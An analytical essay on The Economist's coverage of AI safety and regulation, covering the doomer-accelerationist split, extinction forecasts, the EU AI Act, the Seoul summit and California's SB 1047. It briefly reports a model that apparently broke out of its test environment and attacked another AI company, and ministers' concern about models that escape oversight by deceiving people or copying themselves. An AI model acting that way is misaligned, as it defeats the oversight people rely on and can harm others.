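# The Economist on AI safety and regulation through 2024

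## How the paper described doomers, accelerationists and their critics

The Economist is a London-based weekly that has argued for free trade since 1843. It looks like a magazine, but its staff call it a newspaper. It says it supports no party and describes its politics as 19th-century liberalism, in which government should take power and wealth from individuals only when it has an excellent reason. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), that principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a new safety law. Tani (2026), in *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable*, put the paper's subscribers at 1.25 million, though some insiders quibbled with the figure because it seemed to include people who pay only for podcasts. The company has had at least one tie to the AI industry, as its directors in 2021 included Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind. The directors run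 the business, however, and separate trustees protect the paper's editorial independence.

Hardly any articles in The Economist carry a byline, but only the leaders give the paper's official view. Leaders are unsigned editorials, which the staff debate in weekly meetings that any of them may attend. News articles and briefings (long pieces of analysis) are also unsigned and include their writers' judgments, but they do not commit the paper to a policy. A schools brief is an explanatory series for people new to a subject, and the one in the summer of 2024 was about AI. Outsiders sign their own opinions in By Invitation, which its editor called "our guest-essays section" in a newsletter from The Economist (2026). Journalists and guests speak under their own names on *Babbage*, the paper's weekly podcast on science and technology. The pieces that sorted the AI world into camps were reporting,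 explainers and guest essays, so they show how the quarrel looked to the people writing about it. The paper's own position on safety laws appears in its leaders, such as the one of August 2024 on a Californian bill.

### Doomers and boomers

On Friday November 17th 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sacked its chief executive, Sam Altman, without giving a clear reason. Investors and some employees tried to bring him back over the weekend, but the board refused and appointed an interim boss. The next day Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors, announced that Altman would lead a new research team there. An unsigned Economist article from those days, *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world*, described the affair as the most dramatic sign so far of a divide in Silicon Valley between "doomers" and "boomers". It defined doomers as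 people who believe that unchecked AI poses an existential risk to humanity and therefore want stricter regulation. Boomers, whom later articles called accelerationists, play down such fears and stress how much the technology could speed up progress.

The Economist described the split as partly philosophical. Many doomers had taken their ideas from effective altruism, a movement whose worries include extinction by AI. The paper gave the example of Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to start a rival lab, Anthropic. It thought Microsoft also worried about safety but was "not as doomery". The boomers believed in effective accelerationism, which holds that developers should speed AI up, and their most vocal advocate was Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist. Yann LeCun of Meta, the computer scientist Andrew Ng and start-ups such as Hugging Face and Mistral appeared to sympathise, having argued for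 lighter rules. Altman, OpenAI's boss, fitted neither group. He had publicly called for "guardrails" while releasing more powerful models, and OpenAI itself was a non-profit with a profit-seeking subsidiary.

The Economist also explained the split by money, noting that the camps matched positions in the market. Doomers tended to be well-funded early movers with proprietary models, which outsiders can use but not copy. Boomers were more often smaller firms that were catching up and preferred open-source software. ChatGPT had gained 100m users in two months, Anthropic was worth $25bn, and Amazon planned to put up to $4bn into it. Leaders in such a fast-moving market have reason to fear newcomers, and strict rules burden newcomers too. The Economist therefore suspected that commercial interest added force to the doomers' case. Venture capitalists might love open-source models because these let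 the start-ups they back catch up cheaply.

This is a shrewd reading of why a firm might lobby for rules, but it fits the facts loosely. Meta, one of the world's richest companies, gave its models away, and Apple hardly mentioned AI; the article acknowledged both exceptions. It also conflated people who hold a belief with companies that hold a market share. Having a lead and a proprietary model does not make anyone at Google fear extinction, though some Google staff had signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked the danger with nuclear war and pandemics. A wish to protect the leader's position also cannot explain why OpenAI's directors threw the leading company into chaos. The article's best observation, made almost in passing, was that none of the companies that backed the May statement had paused its own work.

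Altman returned within days. Fortune (2023) reported a new board led by Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and including Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary. Only one of the previous directors was certain to stay.

The following month The Economist ran a guest essay by Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, that scorned both camps. The essay, which Farrell republished as *The Singularity is Nigh!*, compared the rift to a religious schism and traced both sects to a 1993 essay by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge had predicted that people would build superhuman intelligence within about three decades and that ordinary human history would then end, an event called the Singularity. Optimists such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil saw this as a promise of immortality, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, saw it as a threat and founded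 a "rationalist" movement to improve human reasoning and keep AI from destroying humankind. According to Farrell, the movement's ideas explain why OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit. The rival creed was Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, in which Farrell counted the words "we believe" 113 times.

The comparison is funny but partly unfair, because a taste for fan fiction is no evidence about Yudkowsky's arguments. But Farrell was mostly complaining about which concerns got attention. At the British government's AI summit that November, the main programme dealt with existential risk and the technology's promise, and organisers moved everything else to a side event called the AI Fringe. Rachel Coldicutt, a British technology thinker, had to arrange a "Fringe of the Fringe" to discuss communities, transparency and power. Farrell wanted those people included in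 the main discussion, which is reasonable whatever the odds of catastrophe.

### Putting odds on the apocalypse

The Economist's science pages had already covered the odds in July 2023. *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* opened with the physicist Enrico Fermi, who before the first nuclear test offered colleagues a bet on whether the blast would set fire to the atmosphere. Another physicist had calculated that it almost certainly would not. The article presented AI as the newest doomsday threat and described a recent study that had tried to estimate the risk.

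The study was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up some of its results with the institute. Some were experts in subjects that bear on existential risk. The others were "superforecasters", generalists with a proven record of predicting near-term events. Everyone first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate online groups, and later merged the groups so that the two kinds had to argue with each other before submitting new forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the results, reports 59 questions and dozens of hours of work for a typical participant. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked soon enough to pay people for accuracy, the tournament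 also offered rewards for giving persuasive reasons.

After all that argument, the AI experts still thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by the end of the century at 2.1% and the chance of extinction at 0.38%. The experts' figures were 12% and 3%. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes all four figures from the article. The two groups differed, among other things, over how societies would respond as the danger grew.

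Superforecasters have a track record, though only over short periods. Experts know the subject, but people who already fear a technology are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers. Later evidence has weakened the case for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimate, which rested on their accuracy. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had resolved by then and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated progress in AI, however. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that language models did much better on tests of mathematics and general knowledge than either group had forecast, and that the superforecasters missed by more. This doesn't prove that the experts' 3% is right, since results on a mathematics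 test in 2025 are little evidence about extinction in 2100.

Specialists are also divided. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. The survey found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research also worried least. This could equally mean that learning about the problem alarms people or that alarmed people go and learn about it.

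### 2024: ordinary rules and a third camp

On May 26th 2024 The Economist published *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, by Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley (2024), two of the directors who had sacked Altman. They wrote about corporate governance and hardly touched on extinction. OpenAI's founders had designed the company so that a non-profit board could hold its profit-making part to the mission of benefiting all humanity. Toner and McCauley wrote that if any company could have governed itself while building advanced AI, it was OpenAI, and it had failed. They argued that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit, so governments should start building effective rules at once.

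One company is weak evidence for a general law, and the two authors were parties to the dispute. OpenAI's new board replied in The Economist a few days later. Kachwala (2024), in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, reported for Reuters that the board cited a review which found that worries about the pace of AI development had not caused the sacking. The board also called Altman "highly forthcoming". Toner's public complaint was that Altman had not been honest with the old board, and the new directors' good experience with him since then does not answer it. Both sides agreed on the main point, that AI needs effective regulation. The exchange weakens The Economist's account of the November 2023 sacking as a fight between doomers and boomers, because six months later neither side described it that way.

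By August the paper was dividing the debate differently. *AI needs regulation, but what kind, and how much?*, part of that summer's schools brief, still described an "AI safety" camp, "also known as 'AI doomers'", and explained its reasoning at more length. The camp feared that if AI systems learned to improve themselves, each generation could quickly build a stronger one, ending in a superintelligence with motives unlike those of its makers. It also feared cyber-attacks and help with bioweapons. Its opponents were now the AI ethics camp, whose best-known members were Emily Bender of the University of Washington and Timnit Gebru, formerly of Google. They regard extinction as speculation and want attention on harms that already exist.

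The brief listed many problems that AI had already caused. Google Photos had labelled black people as gorillas. A system for scanning job applications favoured men even without access to names or genders. Algorithms that helped decide who got a bank loan or child benefit had shown racial bias, and writers and artists were suing over the use of their work in training. After a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where such problems got more time than distant ones, The Economist concluded that the ethics camp "now has the ear of policymakers". The paper thought this sensible, since lawmakers do well to deal first with harms they can see.

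Nine months earlier the paper had found regulators receptive to the doomers. Policy can change in that time, but the brief's new verdict was too simple even for August. The brief ends with a Californian bill that would make AI firms build a "kill switch" into their systems, a measure that has little to do with biased loan decisions. Another August article, *Is Xi an AI doomer?*, described a government that was listening to the doomers.

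That article challenged a favourite argument of Western accelerationists, who say that Chinese developers work without restraint and the West therefore must not slow down. It reported that China's elite was split. Zhu Songchun, a party adviser who directs a state-backed programme to build human-level AI, compared the task to the Mao-era push for long-range nuclear weapons. The science minister and the state's economic planners also wanted speed, and most security officials feared falling behind America more than they feared AI itself. A group of eminent scientists opposed them. Andrew Chi-Chih Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing award, computing's highest prize, had said that AI threatens humanity more than nuclear or biological weapons do. The disagreement had helped to remove a planned national AI law from the government's agenda.

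The evidence about Xi Jinping's own views was suggestive but indirect. Xi had written to Yao in June to praise his work. In July a meeting of the party's central committee listed AI risks beside biohazards and natural disasters and called for the first time for monitoring of AI safety. A study guide for officials, which Xi reportedly edited, said they should give up growth that came "at the cost of sacrificing safety". Party documents can say such things for years without slowing any laboratory's work, and The Economist left its headline's question open. The article argues more convincingly against the idea that China was unworried about AI, because it cites named officials and scientists who disagreed in public.

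In the same month the blogger Yglesias (2024) attacked the vocabulary in *What the AI debate is really about*, pointing out that few people who raise safety concerns think humanity is doomed. An unregulated electricity market would pollute and kill, yet nobody calls supporters of utility regulation "electricity doomers". They just think that a powerful technology does great harm if people proceed carelessly. Yglesias also considered "optimist" misleading, because most people given that label do not expect superintelligence and argue about AI as they argued about crypto or social media.

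Yglesias was writing about the debate in general, but the objection also applies to The Economist. Its 2023 definition of "doomer" combined a belief about extinction with a wish for stricter rules, and many people want stricter rules without holding that belief. The argument in Toner and McCauley's essay relies only on a distrust of the profit motive. The schools brief stretched the word further by including cyber-attacks among "doomer scenarios", although people who don't fear extinction might worry about those too. Some people do fit the label, such as Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who later wrote the book "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies". But readers who see a modest proposal given the same label as that book may dismiss it without considering it.

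In September 2024, *Babbage*, The Economist's podcast, spent two episodes on the question Yglesias thought people were really arguing about, whether machines will soon outthink humans. The Economist's *AGI, part one* (2024) discussed what artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means. The Economist's *AGI, part two* (2024), dated September 11th, discussed whether today's language models are the right way to build it. Its guests included Gary Marcus, Steven Pinker and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field. Safety came up as one of the "technological and ethical challenges". A later episode, The Economist's *OpenAI’s alarming escape* (2026), covers a model that broke out of its test environment and attacked another AI company.

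### The worried race on

A briefing of July 2025, *AI labs' all-or-nothing race leaves no time to fuss about safety*, describes an industry that no longer fits the camps of 2023. It says that innovators do not usually panic about their own invention, and that it is stranger still for them to panic and press ahead. It takes its estimates of the danger from two scientists: Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of human extinction at 10-20%, and Bengio, who favours the top of that range. Its account of the lab heads' views relies mainly on their public calls for caution and on qualms that unnamed "grandees" express in private. Some lab heads have made stronger statements on the record. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10-25% chance of disaster on the scale of civilisation, and Altman calling superintelligence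 "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

Lab leaders who worry about AI build it regardless. Elon Musk signed a call for a moratorium and launched the chatbot Grok a few months later. Altman planned to spend $500bn in America alone. The Economist explained that each lab believes the others would carry on if it stopped, so stopping would achieve nothing, and that whoever gets there first will collect most of the benefit. A lab whose AI could do AI research would also pull further ahead with every improvement. Governments reason in the same way. J.D. Vance, America's vice-president, had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and China, despite its worried scientists, showed little sign of stepping back.

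Some of the briefing's evidence suggests that AI is advancing faster than observers expect. The Forecasting Research Institute asked biologists and professional forecasters when an AI would match a top team of human virologists. The median biologist answered 2030 and the median forecaster 2034. When the researchers tested o3, an OpenAI model already in use, it performed at that level. A report card from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, found that only three labs, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were making meaningful efforts to check whether their models pose large-scale risks.

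The briefing also covers the optimists. LeCun expects superintelligent systems to work for people as a kind of staff. Altman, whom the briefing had earlier counted among those calling for urgent rules, promises near the end that people will still love their families and swim in lakes. In 2023 the paper had treated this mix of warning and optimism as peculiar to Altman and OpenAI. Two years later it was normal across the industry, and the briefing shows why good intentions do little to change it. Researchers are working on ways to see inside a model and to make its stated reasoning match its real reasoning. If these make the model slower or more expensive to run, a careful lab may lose to a careless one, which then owns the system that most needed the safeguards. No company can escape this problem alone, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*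 calls for coordination among all relevant companies and governments.

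## The Seoul summit and the EU AI Act

Governments have tried to coordinate AI companies through a binding law, the European Union's (EU) AI Act, and through voluntary promises collected at a series of international summits. The second summit met in Seoul in May 2024. The Economist covered the law in a news article of December 2023, and both the law and the summit in its schools brief of August 2024, neither of which is a leader.

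### A mixed bag

Negotiators from the European Parliament, the member governments and the European Commission, the EU's executive, agreed on the act in the early hours of December 9th 2023, after nearly 40 hours of talks. The Economist's *Europe, a laggard in AI, seizes the lead in its regulation* called the result "a bit of a mixed bag". The article, which The Straits Times (2023) reprinted three days later, admired the process. Public consultations had begun in 2018, a group of 52 experts had advised, and 1,250 groups and individuals had commented on a white paper. The Economist thought this diligence had produced a coherent approach, much like product-safety law. The Commission's first draft, of April 2021, mainly regulated how AI is used rather than how developers build it, to give the technology room to evolve, and set stricter rules for riskier uses.

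That logic suits the model behind ChatGPT less well than a tool with one job, because such a model has no particular purpose until somebody gives it one. The European Parliament therefore wanted rules for these "foundation models" themselves. About three weeks before the deal, Germany, France and Italy disrupted the talks by rejecting such rules. Fortune (2023) reported that the three wanted firms such as OpenAI to regulate themselves, with stricter rules only for companies that offer high-risk applications. The negotiators put duties on model-makers anyway. Some critics thought these too light, and Verfassungsblog's *What’s Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) listed the lack of mandatory basic safety standards among the gaps. Within two days of the deal, Mistral, a French start-up, had released a freely downloadable model that matched or beat GPT-3.5 on many tests.

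By August 2024 the law was finished, and the schools brief *AI needs regulation, but what kind, and how much?* summarised it as "mostly a product-safety document". To explain how the law grades risks, the brief reused two examples from the December article: an AI writing assistant needs no regulation, whereas a service that assists radiologists does.

The example is sound where it concerns radiologists. Software that marks suspicious spots on a scan can miss a tumour, and European law on medical devices already covers such software. The AI Act adds requirements for faults specific to AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a later amendment, lists these as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. The maker would have to show, for example, that it had dealt with the risk that a system trained mostly on men's scans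 would miss disease in women.

The act regulates the writing assistant more than the brief suggested, although it does not class such a tool as high-risk. If the assistant drafts whole passages, its maker has to mark them as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. The company that built the underlying model also has duties. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

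Providers of the most powerful models must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents. So the brief was right that only these models face "strict rules", but a reader could easily conclude that other models face no rules at all.

The brief wrongly listed real-time facial recognition in public spaces as banned "outright". The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* forbids real-time biometric identification in public for law enforcement, unless police strictly need it for purposes such as finding an abduction victim. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists three such exceptions. Parliament had wanted a full ban in June 2023, as Biometric Update noted, but gave it up in the December deal. The mistake may have come from an earlier Economist article, which used the words "might need to be banned outright" to describe the logic of the 2021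 draft.

The dates are correct. Parliament voted for the act in March 2024, the EU completed its passage in May, and it came into force on August 1st. But the first bans did not apply until February 2025, and the duties on general-purpose models did not apply until that August, so when the brief was published no company yet had to obey any of the rules it described.

The brief also said the act had "cemented the bloc's role as the setter of global digital standards". A few months before the December deal, the paper had argued nearly the reverse in *Why the EU will not remain the world's digital über-regulator*, which is excerpted at length in Impertinencias' *By focusing on regulation, the European Union risks falling further behind* (2023). Europe's influence over privacy and social media came from the size of its market, since foreign firms must follow European rules to sell there. The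 article doubted that this would work for AI, where Europe had few companies of its own. In 2022, 54% of AI model makers were American and 3% were German, the largest share of any EU country. Private investment in AI between 2013 and 2022 was $249bn in America and $7bn in Germany. Henry Farrell, who later mocked both doomers and accelerationists in the paper, predicted that American power would eventually overwhelm Europe's.

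These figures are a reason to doubt that other countries will copy Europe. The act can still bind foreign firms, because it covers anyone who sells AI in the EU. Its duties on model-makers therefore fall mostly on American firms.

### America, Britain and China

The schools brief placed governments on a spectrum, with countries that relied mostly on self-regulation at one end. These included the Gulf states, Britain and, above all, America. Congress talked about AI but passed no law, because members feared stifling an industry that America led and letting China catch up. The country's most important legal directive was therefore President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required any firm that used more than 10^26 computational operations to train a model to notify the authorities and share the results of its safety tests. Smaller models were subject only to voluntary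 commitments.

Europe's law contains a similar threshold, which the brief left out. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's figure. A company that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations would have had nothing to report under the American rule but would have faced Europe's strictest duties. Those duties, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, go beyond Biden's requirement that firms disclose their test results. They require firms to run the tests, including deliberate attacks on the model, and then reduce the risks.

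China was at the tough end of the range. The brief argued that its government cared less about protecting humanity, or even Chinese citizens, than about controlling information. Training data and outputs had to be "true and accurate" and reflect "the core values of socialism". Because language models make things up, every company would be breaking the rules, and officials could punish whichever they liked. The brief's account of the motive is a guess, and it gives no example of such selective punishment. Its wording was also out of date. Chinese regulators had demanded true and accurate output in a draft of April 2023, but the rules that took effect that August kept the demand for socialist values and required companies only to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

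Europe came "somewhere in the middle", which shows the weakness of a single scale. It measures how hard a government presses companies, but not what it presses them to do. Strict censorship is little guide to how a country will treat a model that can help design a weapon. The Economist itself reported that month that China's elite was divided on that subject.

### What governments and companies signed in Seoul

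The British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 focused on frontier models, the most capable of the day. Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit on May 21st and 22nd 2024. The schools brief claimed that the AI ethics camp had won over policymakers. It based this claim on the discussions in Seoul, which it described as "less about far-off x-risks" and more about present harms.

The summit's documents give a different picture. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, reproduced in the archive AGORA (2024), lists the promises that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, made on the first day. Each company promised to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, check how close its models were to them, and explain how it would keep the risks below them. If it could not do so, it would not develop or deploy the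 model. The companies were to publish frameworks covering these points before the next summit, in France. More firms had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

A weakness of these promises is that each company sets its own limits, with advice from governments and others, and then judges whether it has exceeded them. Yoshua Bengio, quoted in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, welcomed the commitments but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. A promise to abandon dangerous models also has little bearing on problems such as biased hiring software.

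On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement about severe risks, including models that help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons. It also covered models that escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission, which is close to the doomers' central fear. The ministers wanted proposals for shared risk thresholds in time for the French summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* noted that China attended, but China is not on the list of signatories. Ten countries and the EU also agreed to work towards an international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models and study their risks. The Star's news report *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) described AI safety as "front and centre of the agenda".

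Some evidence supports the brief's version. Aidan Gomez, the boss of the AI company Cohere, was glad that Britain and the industry had focused more since Bletchley on "the most pressing concerns", and he named misinformation, data security and bias. The governments also added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to the agenda beside safety, and the leaders' session on the first day dealt with both. But in the texts that Australia's Department of Industry published in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), innovation covered investment, better public services, access to AI for small firms and chips that use less power. Inclusivity meant sharing the benefits with poorer countries and vulnerable groups, and teaching people about AI.

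The words "bias", "discrimination" and "deepfake" do not appear in the leaders' declaration, the statement on safety science or the ministers' statement. Copyright appears once, in a passage about encouraging innovation. The brief described what people talked about, and speeches can differ from communiqués. But in these documents the agenda had expanded to include economic growth, while the harms that worry the ethics camp got little space. This matters for the brief's larger claim, because a government can want more AI investment without having listened to Emily Bender or Timnit Gebru.

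### How the forecasts turned out

The brief expected the drift away from existential risk to continue at the next "AI-safety summit, if it is still called that". This was easy to predict, because the leaders in Seoul had already called the French meeting the "AI Action Summit" in their May declaration. The summit took place in Paris in February 2025. Its final statement only acknowledged a need for cooperation on governing AI and contained none of the risk thresholds that ministers had hoped for. ECFR's *Regulate or stagnate* (2025) reported that America still refused to sign it. Britain, which had started the series of summits, did not sign either. J.D. Vance warned at the summit against hand-wringing about safety. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. India hosted the next meeting, the "AI Impact Summit", in February 2026.

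The brief was right about the trend, but later events have weakened its explanation that the change was a victory for people worried about present harms. The governments in Paris mostly wanted a share of the industry, and Vance objected to regulation of either kind.

Donald Trump also revoked Biden's order on January 20th 2025, the first day of his new term, as the brief had said people feared he would. The order, America's most important AI rule, had lasted 15 months, and revoking it ended the duty to report models above 10^26 operations. American states, notably California, had begun writing their own laws partly because they expected the order to be revoked.

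The forecast about international bodies was less accurate. Three efforts were under way in 2024: the summits with their safety institutes, the "Hiroshima Process", and an advisory body at the United Nations. The G7 group of rich democracies had begun the Hiroshima Process, and the OECD, a larger group of mostly rich countries, was taking it over. The brief predicted that the three efforts would "probably converge" into a new organisation, and described several proposed models. OpenAI wanted something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Microsoft preferred a gentler model, the body that sets rules for aviation. Academics proposed a shared laboratory like CERN. The EU supported a compromise modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews research and has no regulatory power.

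The governments in Seoul praised all three efforts without proposing to combine them, and no merger followed. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel, although the summits already had one source of expert advice in the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which Bengio led. Both follow the weakest of the four models, the review of research. Governments can easily agree to such reviews because they oblige nobody to do anything. A nuclear-style inspectorate would need America and China to let outsiders into their laboratories, and America would not even sign the Paris statement.

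### The AI Act in late 2026

The EU kept its AI Act but postponed much of it. Businesses had been complaining about European rules for years. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Daniel Ek of Spotify did so in a guest essay for The Economist in August 2024. By May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) was describing a "deregulatory turn" in Brussels. It argued that the real obstacles to European technology were a lack of funding, divided markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure. The Economist had made a similar diagnosis in 2023, when it urged the EU to complete its single digital market.

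In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the act. The amendment took effect on July 27th 2026, six days before most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. The law firm Cooley set out the new timetable.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| First bans on certain uses | February 2nd 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2nd 2025 | unchanged |
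| Enforcement powers of the EU's AI Office | August 2nd 2026 | unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing | August 2nd 2026 | December 2nd 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2nd 2027 | August 2nd 2028 |
| Ban on "nudification" systems | none | December 2nd 2026 |

The radiology service in the brief will therefore not have to meet the act's high-risk requirements until four years after the brief appeared. If its maker puts it on sale before that deadline and doesn't significantly change the design, the maker can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the requirements.

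According to the amendment's preamble, the rules were delayed because the technical standards for compliance were late, as were the national authorities meant to check it. In 2023 The Economist had admired the coherence of a law that grades AI by its uses, but the rules on uses were the ones delayed. The rules for models, which Germany, France and Italy had resisted and which fitted the original design badly, took effect on time. One likely reason is that they apply to a small number of large companies, whereas the rules on uses cover hospitals, schools, factories and police forces, each with its own regulators.

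Since December 2nd 2026 the EU has also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban covers systems not built for this if such images are a foreseeable result and the safeguards are inadequate. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35m or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The schools brief had recommended this kind of law, giving "criminalising deepfakes" as an example.

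Such harms are easier to recognise than speculative ones, but not always easier to stop. On December 3rd NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge the ban, and its success will depend largely on whether the authorities can find and reach the people who run the sites.

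## California's SB 1047 and the call for a veto

In August 2024 The Economist published a leader, *Regulators are focusing on real AI risks over theoretical ones. Good*, which praised lawmakers for concentrating on harms AI was already causing. It asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to veto SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, had introduced the bill, and the legislature passed it at the end of that month. By Newsom's count, California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so the law would have reached much of the industry even without action by Congress.

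### What the bill required

SB 1047, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 computational operations and the computing cost more than $100m at average market prices. From 2027 a state agency could change the operations threshold but not the cost threshold, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model, meaning it trained the model further, took on duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10m.

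SB 1047's cost test can exclude a model that may be as capable as one the bill covers. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations when that much computing costs $250m, and the bill covers it. If prices fall by two-thirds over the next two years, a start-up could repeat the same training for about $83m, and its model would not be covered. The legislators intended this. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that they added the cost test because computing keeps getting cheaper and they did not want to burden small firms.

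The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms" that a model caused or materially enabled. These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500m of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill also covered harm on that scale from a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity counted too. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

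The bill required a company to protect a covered model against theft and misuse, and to write a safety and security protocol, before training it. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for critical harms, including those that might arise after someone modified the model, and when it would shut the model down. The company also had to be able to shut the model down promptly, which is the "kill switch" mentioned in the newspaper articles. This requirement applied only to models and copies that the company still controlled.

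Before release, the company would have to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026 an outside auditor would check its compliance every year. The company would also have to report safety incidents to the state's attorney-general within 72 hours.

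If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to the public, the state could fine the company up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or $25m for the $250m model. The limit for later violations was 30%, or $75m.

The bill also protected employees who went to the attorney-general or the labour commissioner with evidence that a company was breaking the rules. It also protected those who reasonably believed that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small to be covered by the rest of the bill and nobody had broken a law. Contractors and unpaid safety advisers counted as employees.

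Wiener had softened the bill on August 15th. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes. Wiener scrapped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. Companies no longer had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. They had to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, as an earlier draft had required. One change made the bill tougher by requiring companies to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions.

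The most important amendment, requested by the AI company Anthropic, limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. A company that ignored its own protocol without causing either would not have been fined. Brookings concluded that the attorney-general could no longer sue over careless practices before harm was imminent. That overstates the change a little, because the final text still allowed the attorney-general to seek a court order against any violation.

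### Why The Economist wanted a veto

The Economist began by saying that in 2023 people had feared AI was moving too fast, but by August 2024 they were more worried that companies had oversold it. Meanwhile, lawmakers had come to see the need to deal with problems AI was already causing, such as biased lending decisions, deepfakes and the unlicensed use of artists' work. These harms are specific enough to write laws about. South Korea, for example, had banned deepfake videos of politicians in the 90 days before an election. For other problems, the courts could decide, as with copyright, or governments could clarify existing rules.

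That is a good defence of those laws, although the leader repeated the schools brief's mistaken claim that the EU had banned police from using live facial recognition. The defence is not an argument against SB 1047, because a legislature can pass more than one law. California had more than 30 AI bills in progress that summer, most of them unrelated to catastrophe.

The Economist next argued that nobody can easily quantify future existential risk, so it is hard to legislate against it now. The premise is fair. Forecasters who spent months on the question in 2022 ended up with estimates of the chance of extinction that differed eightfold. But SB 1047 did not depend on those estimates. It covered harms far short of extinction, such as a cyberattack that does $500m of damage, and a court can decide whether a company took reasonable care without knowing the odds of extinction by 2100. The Economist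 might have argued that nobody can tell whether a safety law is worth its cost without knowing those odds, but it did not estimate the cost either.

The Economist then said the bill rested mostly on a "quasi-religious belief" in large-scale catastrophe, even though governments tightly control the tools and materials for nuclear and biological weapons. This argument is convincing for nuclear weapons, since no chatbot can supply enriched uranium. It is weaker for biological weapons, because ordinary laboratories use much of the same equipment. It does not apply to cyberattacks, which The Economist had listed among the bill's targets one paragraph earlier in the same leader.

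The leader added that "as things stand" it was hard to see how a large model could kill people or destroy things. That was a reasonable judgment of 2024's chatbots, but the legislators had written about what future models might do.

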